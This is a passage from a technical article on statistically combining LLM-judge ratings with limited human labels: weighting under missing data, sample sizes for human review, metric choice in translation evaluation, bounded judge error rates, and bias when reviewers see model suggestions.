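Deployment records often lack features as well as labels. In *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) group the records by which fields are missing. For each group, they hide the same fields in the complete records and have a model fill them in. They then compare an estimate from these filled-in records with one from the records where the fields are actually missing. After inverse probability weighting of both sets, the two estimates should differ only by chance, so the researchers can use any difference to reduce the random error in the main estimate.

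A simulation used 5,000 records, with missingness that depended only on recorded information, to estimate three regression coefficients. The tuned method without weights gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value 69.0% of the time for one coefficient and 90.4% for another. With the new method, coverage was 94% to 95% for all three, and the intervals were at least 40% narrower than those from weighting the complete records alone. The weights came from a correctly specified model of the missingness. The new method isn't doubly robust, and its coverage fell sharply when that model was wrong and the predictions were poor.

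Like the earlier weighting methods, these methods fail when selection depends on unrecorded information. Song and colleagues made houses above a certain price 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a recorded price. Every method they tried gave biased estimates, including the one that used only the recorded prices.

### How many cases people still need to review

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews a study needs if a judge rates all N items and people rate a random subset. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the required precision without a judge, and let ρ² be the squared correlation between the human ratings and those predicted from the judge. The number of human reviews needed is about

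n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²)].

To match the precision of 200 human labels (n* = 200) when ρ² = 0.7, a study needs 65 human reviews if it has 2,000 machine ratings and 93 if it has 400. More machine ratings can't reduce the number of human reviews below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. For the judge in the posts example, ρ² is about 0.37, so matching the precision of 1,000 human labels would take at least 630 human reviews.

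Reviews are most useful where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. Kim gives an example with two kinds of item, 500 of each, and a target of 200. If ρ² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.3 for the other, people need to review at least 94 items, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Reviewing 150 of the first and 45 of the second also reaches the target but takes 195 reviews. Reviewing the same share of both kinds comes much closer to the minimum, at about 101 reviews by Kim's formula. Kim finds that uneven allocation reduces the number of reviews by up to 12.9% when ρ² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, but by barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

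The value of ρ² has to come from a pilot study, and a pilot that overestimates it leads to too few reviews. If the pilot estimate were 0.7 but the true value were 0.5, the 65 reviews and 2,000 machine ratings would be worth only about 126 human ratings. Kim also assumes that the human ratings are correct.

### Choosing a judge by the labels it saves

Evaluators often want to know which of two systems is better, and by how much. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the tuned method to this question in machine translation. For each sentence, the paper takes the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. If far more sentences lack human scores than have them, an automatic metric saves a share of human labels equal to the squared correlation between these two differences. A correlation of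 0.63 would save about 40%.

One test of combining human scores with automatic metrics used six datasets from an annual translation competition, each with 11 to 17 systems and 25 to 35 metrics. Each trial drew 20 to 200 sentences with human scores and 800 without. Nominal 95% intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model, contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Combining these scores with the human ones brought coverage close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human scores alone.

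Researchers usually choose a metric by how well it reproduces people's ranking of the systems. Ranking the metrics by how many human labels they save gave a substantially different order. Even a metric that tends to score sentences opposite to people can save labels, because λ can be negative. Scoring both systems on the same sentences also helps. Using different sentences raised the variance of the combined estimate by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

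The method is less reliable with very few human labels. In simulations with small samples, the standard significance test too often found differences between equally good systems. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a safer alternative, though it requires the score differences to be symmetrically distributed.

### Limits on the judge's error rates

Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates and work backwards. Rearranging the formula for the share of cases that the judge marks gives

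θ = (share marked − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the judge that marks 9.5% of posts, this is (9.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 6%. When violations are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. A false positive rate of 4% instead of 5% would change the estimate to 7.2%, whereas a true positive rate of 79% instead of 80% would change it only to 6.1%.

Small human samples give poor estimates of the judge's true and false positive rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) therefore restrict each rate to a 75% credible interval, a range that has a 75% chance of containing the rate given the human labels. Within these limits, they look for the failure rate and the judge's two rates that together make all the human and machine labels most likely. In the sample of 1,000 posts, the limits would be about 73% to 84% for the true positive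 rate and about 4.7% to 6.4% for the false positive rate.

The limits make the estimate vary less but can bias it, since each interval has a one in four chance of missing the true rate. On a dataset of toxic comments and another of unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives. A version that groups cases by the judge's confidence and sets separate limits for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

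Working backwards from error rates sometimes works where the unweighted correction fails. Among the 500 flagged posts, the judge catches 320 of 400 violations and marks 5 of 100 harmless posts, so moderators who read only those posts would still get the right error rates and the correct violation rate of 6%. But this depends on the judge having the same error rates on unflagged posts. If it marked 20 of the 100 harmless flagged posts instead of 5, the formula would give a violation rate of −17%. Shen and colleagues' method also uses the human labels to estimate the failure rate directly, so it needs a random sample.

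### Human labels influenced by a model

All these corrections assume that people form their own judgement. To save time, a platform might show reviewers the model's suggested label and ask them to confirm or change it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main task was to label 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19, using 20 themes. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

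Of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, 40% won a majority among people who hadn't seen them, compared with 81% to 87% among people who had. The researchers then scored the models against each set of majority labels using F1, a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | F1 against unassisted labels | F1 against labels from people who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
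| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' answers were the same in both columns. The suggestions also changed what the labels implied about the conversations. The unassisted group applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while a group that saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. People who saw suggestions weren't any faster.

The task was subjective, and annotators often disagreed even without suggestions, so some suggestions may have improved the labels. Experts may also be harder to influence than crowdworkers. But even if the suggestions helped, labels influenced by a model's suggestions are not an independent test of that model.

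Reweighting can't fix this, because it changes how much each case counts but leaves its label unchanged. Suppose reviewers see the judge's verdict on each post and accept half of its mistakes, which means 60 of its 120 misses and 235 of its 470 false positives. Even if they labelled all 10,000 posts, so that every weight was 1, they would record 775 violations instead of 600. The judge's apparent error rate would halve, from 5.9% to about 3%. The more often reviewers defer to the judge, the smaller the human-minus-judge differences become, so the correction shrinks and its confidence interval narrows.

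The platform can avoid this by hiding the judge's verdict from reviewers, along with anything else that reveals it. If reviewers need suggestions to get through the workload, they can label a random subset without suggestions. The platform can then use the assisted labels in place of the judge's and correct them with the unassisted labels.
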